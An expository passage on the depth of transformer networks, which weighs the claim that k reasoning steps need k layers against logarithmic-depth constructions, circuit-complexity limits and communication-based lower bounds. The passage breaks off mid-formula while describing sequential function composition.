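# Reasoning steps, network depth and capability thresholds

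## The claim that k reasoning steps need k layers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Many questions also come in stages, each needing the result of the one before. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that a reasoning task with l sequential steps "might require a model with a depth of at least O(l) layers".

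"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" offers this claim as an intuition. The paper surveys abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. In a short passage on possible causes, it says there are few compelling explanations and suggests two: the claim about depth, and the idea that more parameters and more training help a model memorise facts. It gives no proof of the claim about depth and reports no experiment that varied depth. Its graphs plot test scores against training compute and the number of parameters.

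Here O(l) means "in proportion to l, up to some constant factor". (Strictly, O(l) marks an upper limit and Ω(l) a minimum, but the meaning is clear enough.) The sentence therefore allows half a layer per step, or three. The shorter version, that k steps need k layers, sets the constant at one and drops the "might".

### What a transformer does in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which was 512 in the base version of the 2017 model.

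Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. At every position the layer computes three vectors from the one it finds there: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at the same position and at all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings back the average of the values under those weights. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

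where d is the length of a key. If one score is far above the rest, this amounts to a lookup: the position receives a copy of something stored at the one earlier token that matches. The model blocks out later positions, so nothing flows from right to left. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward part, treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by another matrix.

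Both parts of a layer add their results to the vector at a position instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so a result from layer 2 is still available at layer 10 unless a layer in between removes it.

A model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. Its depth is the number of layers. Designers choose the depth before training, so every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

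Attention in layer 5 works on the output of layer 4, so a result that layer 5 produces at one position cannot reach another position before layer 6. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture this as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Within a forward pass, information can move up or to the right but never down, and in a transformer every move to the right also uses up a layer. In older recurrent networks, however, a layer passes its result to the same layer at the next token, so the longest possible chain of computation grows with the length of the text as well as with the number of layers.

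Results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through the output. The model emits a token, the token joins the input, and the next pass starts again from the first layer. In chain of thought, the model uses this process to write out intermediate steps as text before it gives its answer. Wei and colleagues' remark therefore matters most for answers that a model gives in a single forward pass. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, call this implicit reasoning.

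### One link per layer

A serial step is one that cannot start until the previous one has finished. A task may involve many operations but few serial steps. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can run at the same time, then two, then the last one, so three rounds are enough.

Following a chain of references looks less forgiving. Take the prompt "a=3, b=a, c=b, c=?". Three links lead from c to the answer, which makes this a 3-hop question, the same kind of thing as asking for the teacher of the instructor of somebody's father. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, worked out how small transformers solve chains of this sort. Applied to the prompt above, their mechanism goes like this:

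| Layer | What attention does | What the last position now holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins each right-hand side to the variable on its left: "a is 3", "b is a", "c is b" | c |
| 2 | Matches c with "c is b" | b |
| 3 | Matches b with "b is a" | a |
| 4 | Matches a with "a is 3" | 3 |

Layer 3 cannot follow the second link any earlier, because it forms its query from b, which reaches the last position only in layer 2. The first layer pairs tokens and follows no link, so by this method L layers follow L − 1 links. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer model on two-step chains. It got every test chain right when all the tokens had appeared in training, and over 82% right when one had not. They calculate that an eight-layer model with weights set by hand can follow seven steps. When the model wrote out its steps, two layers were enough for a chain of any length, because each intermediate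 result became a new input to the first layer.

In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) had earlier described the natural solution to such chains as a loop that resolves one more variable each round. To see whether trained networks use it, they fitted a simple classifier to each layer's output and checked which variables' values it could recover. Progress along the chain tracked the layers fairly closely in ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, and less closely in BERT, where each layer has its own weights.

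A model with more layers than it needs can still follow a chain about one link per layer. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs that contained chains of up to four links among irrelevant assignments. It reached more than 99.9% accuracy. They then swapped internal vectors for those from a program with a different number at the root of the chain, and recorded where the swap changed the answer. The number moved from one assignment to the next through roughly layers 6 to 9, about one link per layer, although this pattern was faint on the longest chains. It moved towards the question, which is the opposite direction from the table. But when the answer was on the first line of the program, the model could send it straight to the end in the first layer, so it answered some multi-link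 questions without following the chain. This shortcut remained from early in training, when the model had learned to answer with the number on the first line.

### Three versions of the claim

These results show that a network can follow one link per layer and that training can find this method. The claim that k steps need k layers also requires that no method works with fewer than k layers. How the minimum number of layers grows with k is a separate question, with at least three possible answers.

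The strongest version of the claim is that the number of layers must grow in proportion to k. Wei and colleagues had this version in mind, and Yao and colleagues restated it after training small models on questions of two, three and four hops, concluding that the number of layers required grows "linearly in k".

A weaker version of the claim is that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of k. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) treats one layer per step as only the simplest of several solutions. A network can also combine neighbouring steps in pairs, just as eight numbers can be summed in three rounds of pairwise addition. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) likewise puts the maximum number of steps for L layers between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, so the maximum for four layers is between 7 and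 13 steps instead of three.

In the weakest version of the claim, a constant number of layers is enough for some tasks, such as keeping a running total modulo a fixed number, however long the input is.

For a task of 1,000 steps, with the constant factor set at one, the first version requires 1,000 layers and the second about 10. A model with 96 layers, the depth of the largest GPT-3, would fail at this task under the first version and have most of its layers to spare under the second. The same version need not hold for every task. A running total and a chain of references may both have k steps but need different depths.

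The minimum depth a task needs also depends on how wide the network can be. With unlimited width, a shallow network could store the answer to every possible input. For strings of 100 binary symbols, it would have to store 2^100 answers, which is more than 10^30. Theorists therefore usually let width grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and ask how much depth the task needs under that limit.

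The word "step" is also imprecise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications of two numbers, along the longest path through the network. They avoid counting layers because it is unclear whether, for example, a normalisation operation should count as a separate layer. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Those models have a few dozen layers each, so a single layer can perform many operations in sequence. Whether it can perform more than one *reasoning* step depends on how the task is divided into steps.

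What a network of a given depth could compute, what training leads it to learn, and what released models actually do are separate questions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) started from the same expectation as Wei and colleagues, that problems with more stages should use more layers, with the later stages in later layers. In the released models it tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, the depth of computation did not vary with the number of hops. This counts against the idea that large models work through the table above. It does not refute a minimum depth, because we cannot learn how many layers chaining the steps would take from a model that never chains them.

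### Why depth is not the same as size

Parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, is the number of weights that training sets. It grows with both depth and width. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give an approximation for standard transformers:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

The 12 comes from the matrices inside a layer. Attention uses four matrices, each width by width, for the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward part uses two, each four times as large, which adds eight. The formula leaves out the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors.

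Parameter count grows with the square of width, so a network with half the width can have four times as many layers for the same number of parameters. By this formula, a network with 12 layers of width 768 has about 85 million parameters, and so does one with 48 layers of width 384. If a task needed at least 20 layers, only the second network could do it, even though both have the same number of parameters.

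A larger released model sometimes has fewer layers than a smaller one. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes the XGLM family, in which the 2.9-billion-parameter model has 48 layers of width 2,048 and the 7.5-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of width 4,096. Under the proportional version of the claim, the smaller model could carry out a longer chain of reasoning steps.

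Kaplan and colleagues found that trading depth for width hardly affects how well a model predicts ordinary text. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (the average prediction error) of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Depth could still matter for long chains of reasoning, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If only a few tokens in a thousand depend on a long chain, a shallow network could fail on every one of them with little effect on the average.

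Depth does limit very shallow networks. Elhage and colleagues studied small attention-only transformers and found that induction heads formed only in those with at least two layers. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This takes two serial steps. One layer marks each token with its predecessor, and the next layer searches those marks.

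### How a minimum depth could produce a jump

Developers usually make a model deeper and wider at the same time, and they add layers several at a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists eight model sizes. The smallest, at 125 million parameters, has 12 layers. The next three, from 350 million to 1.3 billion, all have 24. The 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models have 32, the 13-billion model has 40, and the 175-billion model has 96.

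Suppose a task needs 36 layers. The six smaller models cannot do it, but the 13-billion-parameter model can, if training has taught it how. Partial progress would not show up in the scores, because a network that has followed 30 of the 36 links holds the wrong variable and can do little better than guess. On a graph of accuracy against parameters, accuracy would stay near chance and then rise sharply at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues identify emergent abilities by this pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes the dispute over whether such jumps are real or result from how tests are scored.

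The explanation predicts that an ability that depends on depth alone should not first appear in GPT-3 between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, because depth stays at 24 layers over that range while width doubles. Wei and colleagues found that three-digit addition and subtraction first appear in the 13-billion-parameter model, which is also the first with more than 32 layers. This is consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it, because width and training compute increased at the same point and nothing in the series separates their effects from those of depth.

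Another result in the survey by Wei and colleagues fits less well with the idea that a lack of layers held small models back. If it did, written steps should help those models most, since each written token allows another pass through the layers. But on mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting did no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. The smaller models must have lacked something besides depth, perhaps the ability to get each single step right.

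## How a transformer can take many steps in few layers

For chains stated in the prompt, the depth needed can grow with only the logarithm of the number of links, so the claim that it must grow in proportion to the number of links is false. In the one-link-per-layer method, only the last position does anything useful in each layer. Every other position runs the same computation and could be joining links of its own. If all the positions do this at once, the length of chain held at a position can double with each layer.

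### Seven links in four layers

A prompt might list seven links in order, from a→b and b→c up to g→h, followed by the question of where they lead from a. If the first layer is spent on pairing and each later layer follows one link, reaching the answer takes eight layers, compared with four for doubling. In the table below, each row is a position in the prompt, and "a–d" means the position holds the stretch of chain from a to d.

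| Position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | a–b | a–b | a–b | a–b |
| b→c | b–c | a–c | a–c | a–c |
| c→d | c–d | b–d | a–d | a–d |
| d→e | d–e | c–e | a–e | a–e |
| e→f | e–f | d–f | b–f | a–f |
| f→g | f–g | e–g | c–g | a–g |
| g→h | g–h | f–h | d–h | a–h |
| Question | a | a–b | a–d | a–h |

The first layer joins the two ends of each link. In each later layer, attention at a link's position picks out the earlier position whose stretch of the chain ends where its own begins. At g→h, for example, layer 2 adds f–g to make f–h, and layer 3 adds d–f to make d–h. At the question, which comes last in the prompt, attention instead picks out the stretch that begins where the question's own stretch ends. The question's stretch grows by one link in layer 2, two in layer 3 and four in layer 4, for a total of seven.

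A transformer can join parts of a chain in parallel, because joining e→f to f→g does not depend on whether the path from a goes through e. By the time the question's position has reached d, the rest of the chain has already been joined at g→h. This wastes a good deal of work, because the network also builds stretches that aren't needed to answer the question.

### The theorem and its limits

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a result of this kind for a task they call k-hop induction heads. Each hop is one induction-head lookup, which finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop starts from the final a, finds the previous a in sixth place and moves to the b after it. The second hop starts from that b, finds the previous b in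 fourth place and moves to the c after it.

They show that a transformer can make k hops in

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. It needs only one attention head per layer, and its width stays constant however long the text or the chain. By this formula seven hops take four layers and 1,000 hops take 11.

The width can stay constant because each position stores only the place where its jump lands and the token there, rather than a whole stretch. The first two layers find the one-hop jump, as in an ordinary induction head. Each later layer looks up the jump stored at the landing place, so the jumps grow to two hops, then four, then eight, and so on. When k is not a power of two, each position also stores a second place and token to keep track of the combined jumps that add up to k, such as four and one for five hops. As printed, the recursion in the proof reaches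 the stated depth when k is a power of two. Other values take one more layer, which does not change how fast the depth grows with k.

The proof places no limit on which functions the network can compute within a single position, so it counts only the resources needed to move information between positions.

Sanford and colleagues give evidence that no method could use even fewer layers, at least for narrow networks, but their argument depends on a conjecture from distributed computing. The "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture concerns many machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with far too little memory to hold the whole input. It states that such machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes each.

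The machines can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. One can also write the one or two rings as a string in which every two hops move along one edge. If there are k nodes in all, k hops cover k/2 edges, which brings the walk back to its starting point if there are two rings and to the far side if there is one. A transformer that made k hops in far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

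The lower bound applies when k grows as a fixed power of the text length, up to the square root of that length, and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. It gives no guarantee for a network whose width exceeds the length of the chain. Large language models usually fall into this category because their widths run into the thousands.

Doubling depends on attention, which lets any position read from any earlier one. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that a recurrent network needs at least k layers to follow k hops, unless its width grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. So something close to the proportional claim holds for recurrent networks when the chain is short compared with the text. They also prove that a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k written tokens unless it is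 very wide.

They also trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. The four-layer network did well up to four hops, the five-layer network up to eight and the six-layer network up to 16, the most they tried. These figures are what we would expect if each added layer doubled the length of the jumps. The attention patterns in the six-layer network also resembled jumps that lengthened from layer to layer, with an eight-hop jump in the last. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. However, the strings were shorter than the networks were wide, so the networks may have relied partly on memorised patterns.

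### Why the order of the facts matters

The facts in the seven-link example came in order, but real prompts may list them in any order. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the order affects how quickly stretches can grow. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* calculates the size of this effect. In its model of a transformer, the first layer pairs the items, and in each later layer every position collects everything held at any earlier position with which it shares an item.

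Suppose the prompt lists b→c, c→d, d→e. In layer 2 the middle link, c→d, can read only from b→c, because d→e comes later, and two stretches merge into one. If the order is instead b→c, d→e, c→d, the middle link comes last and can read from both its neighbours, so three stretches merge at once. The longest stretch held at a link's position grows as 1, 2, 4, 8 with repeated pairing, and as 1, 3, 9, 27 in the most favourable order.

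The question's position adds one of these stretches in each layer after the first. Its reach is therefore a sum, and the two limits are the totals of two geometric series:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−2) = 2^(L−1) − 1

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−2) = (3^(L−1) − 1)/2

| Layers | One link per layer | Doubling, any order | Tripling, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

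The doubling column agrees with the formula of Sanford and colleagues, since ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 ≤ L exactly when k ≤ 2^(L−1) − 1. The tripling column is an upper limit only for networks that use this kind of matching. A network that uses a different method could in principle exceed it.

The paper tested these limits on three-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The facts were pairs of numbers, and the test pairs did not appear in training, so a network could not pass by memorizing them. Accuracy reached 99.6% on three-step chains, which should be possible in any order. It was 46.1% on four-step chains, though the appendix reports 35–40%. On five-step chains, which exceed the upper limit for three layers, it was 25.1%.

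The four-step result is the most informative, because the theory predicts which prompts the network should get right. The question's position covers the first link in layer 2. It can finish in layer 3 only if links two, three and four have already been merged at one position, which requires the third fact to come after both the second and the fourth. The network was right on about 90% of prompts with this order and about 20% of the others. In a random order, the third fact comes last of the three one time in three, so overall accuracy should be about 43%, close to the 46.1% reported.

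The researchers also blocked individual attention connections to see which ones the answer depended on. When the facts were in a favourable order, the connections that mattered followed the predicted route, but they followed no clear route when the same facts were in an unfavourable order.

Merging stretches takes width, because each position has to store several items separately. A three-layer network got 11.9% of three-step chains right at width 128, 72.2% at width 256 and 99.6% at width 512. A four-layer network, which has enough layers to follow the same chains one link at a time, got close to 100% right at width 128. The network that the paper constructs by hand to reach the upper limit is much wider. For three layers and a 25-token prompt, it reserves at least 1,456 coordinates for each item in the vocabulary.

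### Steps that change a state

Many tasks with serial steps involve something other than following a chain of references. For example, a ball is hidden under one of three cups, pairs of cups are swapped eight times, and the task is to say where the ball is. The obvious method is to follow the ball through each swap, which takes eight steps. But each swap can also be written as a small table that lists where a ball in each position would end up. Two consecutive tables can be combined into one without knowing where the ball is. Combining them in pairs reduces eight tables to four, then two, then one, and looking up the ball's starting position in the last table gives the answer.

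*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* had already established this in 2022 for every finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed number of possible states and reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol determines how the state changes. A transformer can reproduce all the states the automaton goes through over T symbols with a depth proportional to log T. Its width has to be proportional to the number of states, and its feed-forward part to the square of that number, because each position holds a table for all the states, not only the current one. These sizes are trivial for three cups but would be impractical for a system with millions of states.

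The paper also reports training transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton. But these solutions generalized poorly. When the task was to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, the networks did worse if the share of 1s differed from the share in training, probably because they had learned to count the 1s and then look up whether that count was odd. They also failed on longer strings. Recurrent networks had neither problem.

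The 2022 construction had a theoretical weakness too. It needed a different set of weights for each input length, as well as special position codes and a network without the running total that real transformers keep at each position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed all three requirements. They prove their result for regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can tell apart from all others. One fixed set of weights recognises strings of any length n if the network runs a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then nine more layers. If each layer may have its own weights, the total falls to

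4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where these half-brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the input thus costs four layers. By this formula 32 layers are enough for any string of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

Their second theorem concerns graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of points and links contains a path from one given point to another. This is harder than following a chain, because several links may leave the same point and the right one isn't known in advance. The method again works by doubling. Suppose the transformer has computed which pairs of points have a path of at most four links. Two points have a path of at most eight links exactly when some midpoint can be reached from the first in at most four links and the second can be reached from that midpoint in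 at most four. Checking every possible midpoint takes two layers per doubling, so the method needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for a graph with n points.

That allows 128 points with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80. But such a network would run out of workspace long before depth became the obstacle. For n points, the proof uses n³ blank tokens as workspace, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. That is already about two million blank tokens for 128 points, and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

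Merrill and Sabharwal tested how much depth training requires in practice, using a harder variant of the cup game. The network reads a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and must give the combined result after each one. They trained networks of different sizes on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements and recorded the furthest point at which each size still had at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several runs.

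With the width held at 512 and the depth varied from 6 to 24 layers, the results lay close to a straight line (r² = 0.93):

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8.

Doubling the length therefore took 4.8 more layers, close to the theorem's four. At 24 layers the line gives a length of about 310, while the theorem guarantees only 16. The number of layers in the construction grows with length at about the same rate as in trained networks, but the construction uses many more layers for a given length.

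They then held the depth at six layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling of the width let the network handle only about seven more rearrangements (r² = 0.98). If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of around 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer one. This estimate is based on only four widths, so the exact figure is unreliable, but width is clearly a very poor substitute for depth on this task.

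### What several dozen layers could do

By the formula of Sanford and colleagues, 21 layers are enough to follow a chain of a million links, and 32 layers are enough for more than two billion. A prompt that named both ends of a million links would need at least two million tokens. A network with several dozen layers could therefore follow chains far longer than any real prompt contains, if it is wide enough and learns the method in training.

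This makes it harder to explain sudden jumps in ability by a lack of layers. Seven layers are enough to follow a chain of 36 links in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 12 layers, has enough for about 2,000 links, so if it fails on a chain of ten, the reason must be something other than having too few layers to follow the chain. This reasoning does not apply to tasks where doubling is unavailable or impractical, for instance because the number of possible states is enormous.

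## What has been proved about tasks that need more depth

Doubling proves that a small number of layers is enough for certain tasks. It is harder to prove that a task needs at least a certain number of layers, because the proof has to rule out every method a shallower network could use, including methods nobody has thought of. Theorists have proved such results, called lower bounds, for transformers by translating the network into a circuit of logic gates and by counting the bits that its layers can carry from one part of the text to another.

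### A fixed number of layers as a shallow circuit

A circuit turns a string of bits into an answer by passing it through logic gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Constant depth means the depth stays the same however long the input is, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A gate can have any number of inputs.

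A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. If some of its inputs are fixed at 0 or 1, it can also test whether at least k of the others are 1, for any chosen k. To count the 1s among n bits, a circuit can run this test in parallel for every k from 1 to n, which takes many gates but very little depth. With a few more levels of gates, the circuit can add n numbers at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of this kind can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the text. That is roughly enough bits to record a position in the text (10 for 1,024 tokens, 20 for about a million), but far too few for one vector to hold a long text.

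The reasoning is simplest when the width is fixed too. The vector at one position then contains c × log₂ n bits for some constant c, so it has at most n^c possible values. A circuit can store the feed-forward part's output for each possible value in a table with n^c rows and look up the right row in constant depth. It can compare a query with a key in the same way, using a table for pairs of vectors. The remaining step, the averaging in attention, consists mostly of adding up n numbers. Each layer of the transformer therefore takes a constant number of levels of gates, and so does a stack of 12 or 96 layers. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives the proof component by component, from the token embedding to the output.

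Some limit on precision is necessary, because a number with infinitely many digits could store the whole text. The exact limit matters less, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

Earlier versions of the result allowed an unrelated circuit for each input length. Such a family of circuits can "solve" problems that no algorithm can, because the circuits can have the answers built in. Merrill and Sabharwal ruled this out by showing that one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any length. Theorists call such a family uniform. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how they then narrowed the class further.

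Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to each transformer layer processing all positions at the same time, which also makes transformers fast to train. They speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

### Rearranging five objects

Deriving a limit on depth from this result requires a task outside TC0. The standard candidate is the word problem of the group A5. This group consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The word problem is to combine a long list of these rearrangements in order. It is the harder variant of the cup game used in the experiments of *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*.

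In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington found that such lists can imitate a large class of circuits called NC1, whose gates have at most two inputs each and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. To imitate an AND gate, the first bit stands for a rearrangement a if it is 1 and for doing nothing if it is 0. The second bit stands for a rearrangement b in the same way. The list applies the first, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either bit is 0, these steps cancel and the objects return to their original order. If both bits are 1, the objects end up in a new order, as long as doing a then b gives a different result from doing b then a.

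Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most n² rearrangements, which is still polynomial. But the trick has to work at every level, because each level uses the results of the one before as its rearrangements. With three or four objects, the results always shrink to "do nothing" after a few levels, while five objects can avoid this. Three cups are therefore an easy case, and *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* includes a method that handles any number of swaps of three cups with a fixed number of layers.

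If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could solve the A5 problem for lists of every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Complexity theorists conjecture that it does not (TC0 ≠ NC1). If they are right, no such transformer exists. Yao and colleagues point out that the same limit would then apply to k-hop questions, because the relations among five people could be exactly the rearrangements in the A5 problem.

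Some other tasks lie outside TC0 under the weaker conjecture that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is checking whether a set of simple if-then rules, known as Horn clauses, is consistent. For many natural tasks, it is not known whether they lie outside TC0. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how knowledge propagates through deep hierarchies of prerequisite concepts and leaves the question open for general threshold circuits.

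These results apply to inputs that grow without limit. If the conjecture holds, a network with any given number of layers must start to fail at some list length. But the argument gives no way to calculate that length, which could be 50 or 50 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. For a fixed k, such as a four-hop question, the limit does not apply, because a circuit of constant depth can perform four steps in sequence.

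The argument also leaves open how fast depth must grow. It implies only that the number of layers must eventually exceed any constant, which holds whether depth grows like log k or like k. For A5, the claim that depth must grow in proportion to k is false, because the result on regular languages shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a list of n rearrangements.

### Counting the bits that reach the end of the question

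Yao and colleagues proved a bound that does grow in proportion to k. It concerns questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", where the prompt contains no facts and the network has to know them from training. For a network with L layers, p bits per number, width d and H attention heads per layer, they prove that

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof splits the question between two people, Alice and Bob, who both know the network's weights. Alice has the relations, which come first in the sentence, and Bob has the name. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so Alice can compute everything at her own tokens without hearing from Bob. Bob has to do the computation at the last four tokens (the name, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon), and all he needs from Alice is the information that attention carries over from her tokens.

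In every layer, each head brings one average to each of Bob's four tokens. Alice's contribution to that average is a vector of at most d numbers with p bits each. She can therefore send Bob everything he needs in

4 × L × H × d × p bits.

Alice does not know the name, so her message must let Bob answer for every possible name. If two lists of relations lead to different answers for even one name, Alice must send a different message for each list. There must therefore be at least as many possible messages as there are different functions that k relations can together produce.

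That number can be small. If every relation sends every entity to itself, there is only one function. To get many functions, Yao and colleagues put all but one of the entities in a ring and make the remaining one a sink, which nothing leaves. They use only two relations, f and g. The relation f moves each entity in the ring one place forward, while g sends whichever entity is at a marked place into the sink and leaves the others where they are.

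In a ring of five, the list f, g, f, f sinks the entity that started one place behind the mark, and f, f, g, f sinks the one that started two places behind. The set of entities that end up in the sink therefore shows where g occurred in the list. This works as long as the ring does not complete a full turn, which is why the theorem requires k ≤ |E| − 2, where |E| is the number of entities.

A second g straight after the first has no effect, so the proof counts only lists without two g's in a row. There are eight such lists of length four, and at least (3/2)^k of length k. Telling (3/2)^k functions apart takes about 0.58k bits, which is more than k/2. Hence

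4LHdp ≥ k/2,

and dividing both sides by 4Hdp gives the theorem.

Yao and colleagues used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16 bits per number, the divisor is

8 × 16 × 768 × 12 = 1,179,648.

For a question with k = 4 hops, the bound is L ≥ 0.0000034, which every network satisfies. The bound requires a second layer only when a question has more than 1.18 million hops, and more than 12 layers only at about 14 million, while the model's text window is 1,024 tokens. The larger dataset has 500 entities, so the theorem's condition on k limits it to at most 498 hops, for which the bound is still far below one layer.

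The proof counts a full vector of 768 numbers for each head, but a head in GPT-2 small passes on only 64. Correcting this reduces the divisor to 98,304, which is still far larger than four. So although Yao and colleagues offer the theorem to explain the growth in depth they saw in training, it cannot explain why a four-hop question should need more layers than a two-hop question in networks of that size.

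The theorem is better understood as describing a trade-off between width and depth. The product of the number of layers, precision, width and number of heads must grow in proportion to k, but increasing any one of the four can be enough. The bound alone would allow a network with twice the width and twice as many heads to have a quarter as many layers.

The proof also assumes that the attention pattern does not change with the name in the question. Bob's four tokens must read from Alice's tokens with the same weights whether the question is about Jennifer or Robert. Otherwise, Alice could not calculate the averages in advance. She would have to prepare for every query that Bob's tokens might form, and the count of bits would no longer hold. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way that name-dependent attention would help. Whether the proof can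 do without the assumption remains open.

The one-hop-per-layer method satisfies this assumption because in each layer the last position reads the next relation, whose place in the sentence does not depend on the person. The methods for following links in the prompt do not satisfy it, because the question's position finds the right link by matching links against the item it currently holds. So the theorem does not contradict the logarithmic solutions.

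### Why doubling is expensive when the facts are in the weights

When the prompt contains the links, joining b→c to c→d gives b→d, which takes no more room than either original link. But if the relations are stored in the weights, and the network joins "instructor of" and "teacher of" before it has identified the person the question is about, the result must be a table with one entry per person.

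For 500 people, each entry takes about nine bits and the table takes about 4,500 bits. A vector in GPT-2 small has 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, so one such table could in principle fit if the network packed it almost perfectly. For 10,000 people, the table takes about 133,000 bits, nearly 11 times what the vector can hold.

The network could instead keep a short code for the pair of relations and leave the table in its weights. But it would then have to store "teacher of the instructor of" as a separate relation. With 500 people and 20 relations, there are 10,000 one-hop facts, 200,000 two-hop facts and 80 million four-hop facts. The feed-forward layers would need to be far wider to hold them all, and the network would have memorized answers to whole questions instead of learning how to work them out.

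Following one relation at a time needs only the current person and the next relation, but it uses a layer for each hop. The proportional claim therefore describes the most efficient *known* method for knowledge in the weights. The size of these tables does not prove that a more efficient method is impossible, and the theorem of Yao and colleagues is too weak to prove it for networks of realistic width.

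### A lower bound without a conjecture

For a long time, theorists could prove firm limits only for a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer will get some answers wrong when composing two functions, as in finding the teacher of somebody's father, if the functions cover more items than the layer has parameters.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that depends on no unproven conjecture. It also makes no assumption about attention patterns. Their task, L-sequential function composition, is like a trail through a series of books. Each book sends the reader to a page in the next, and a separate list gives the line to read on each page. In symbols,

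i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …

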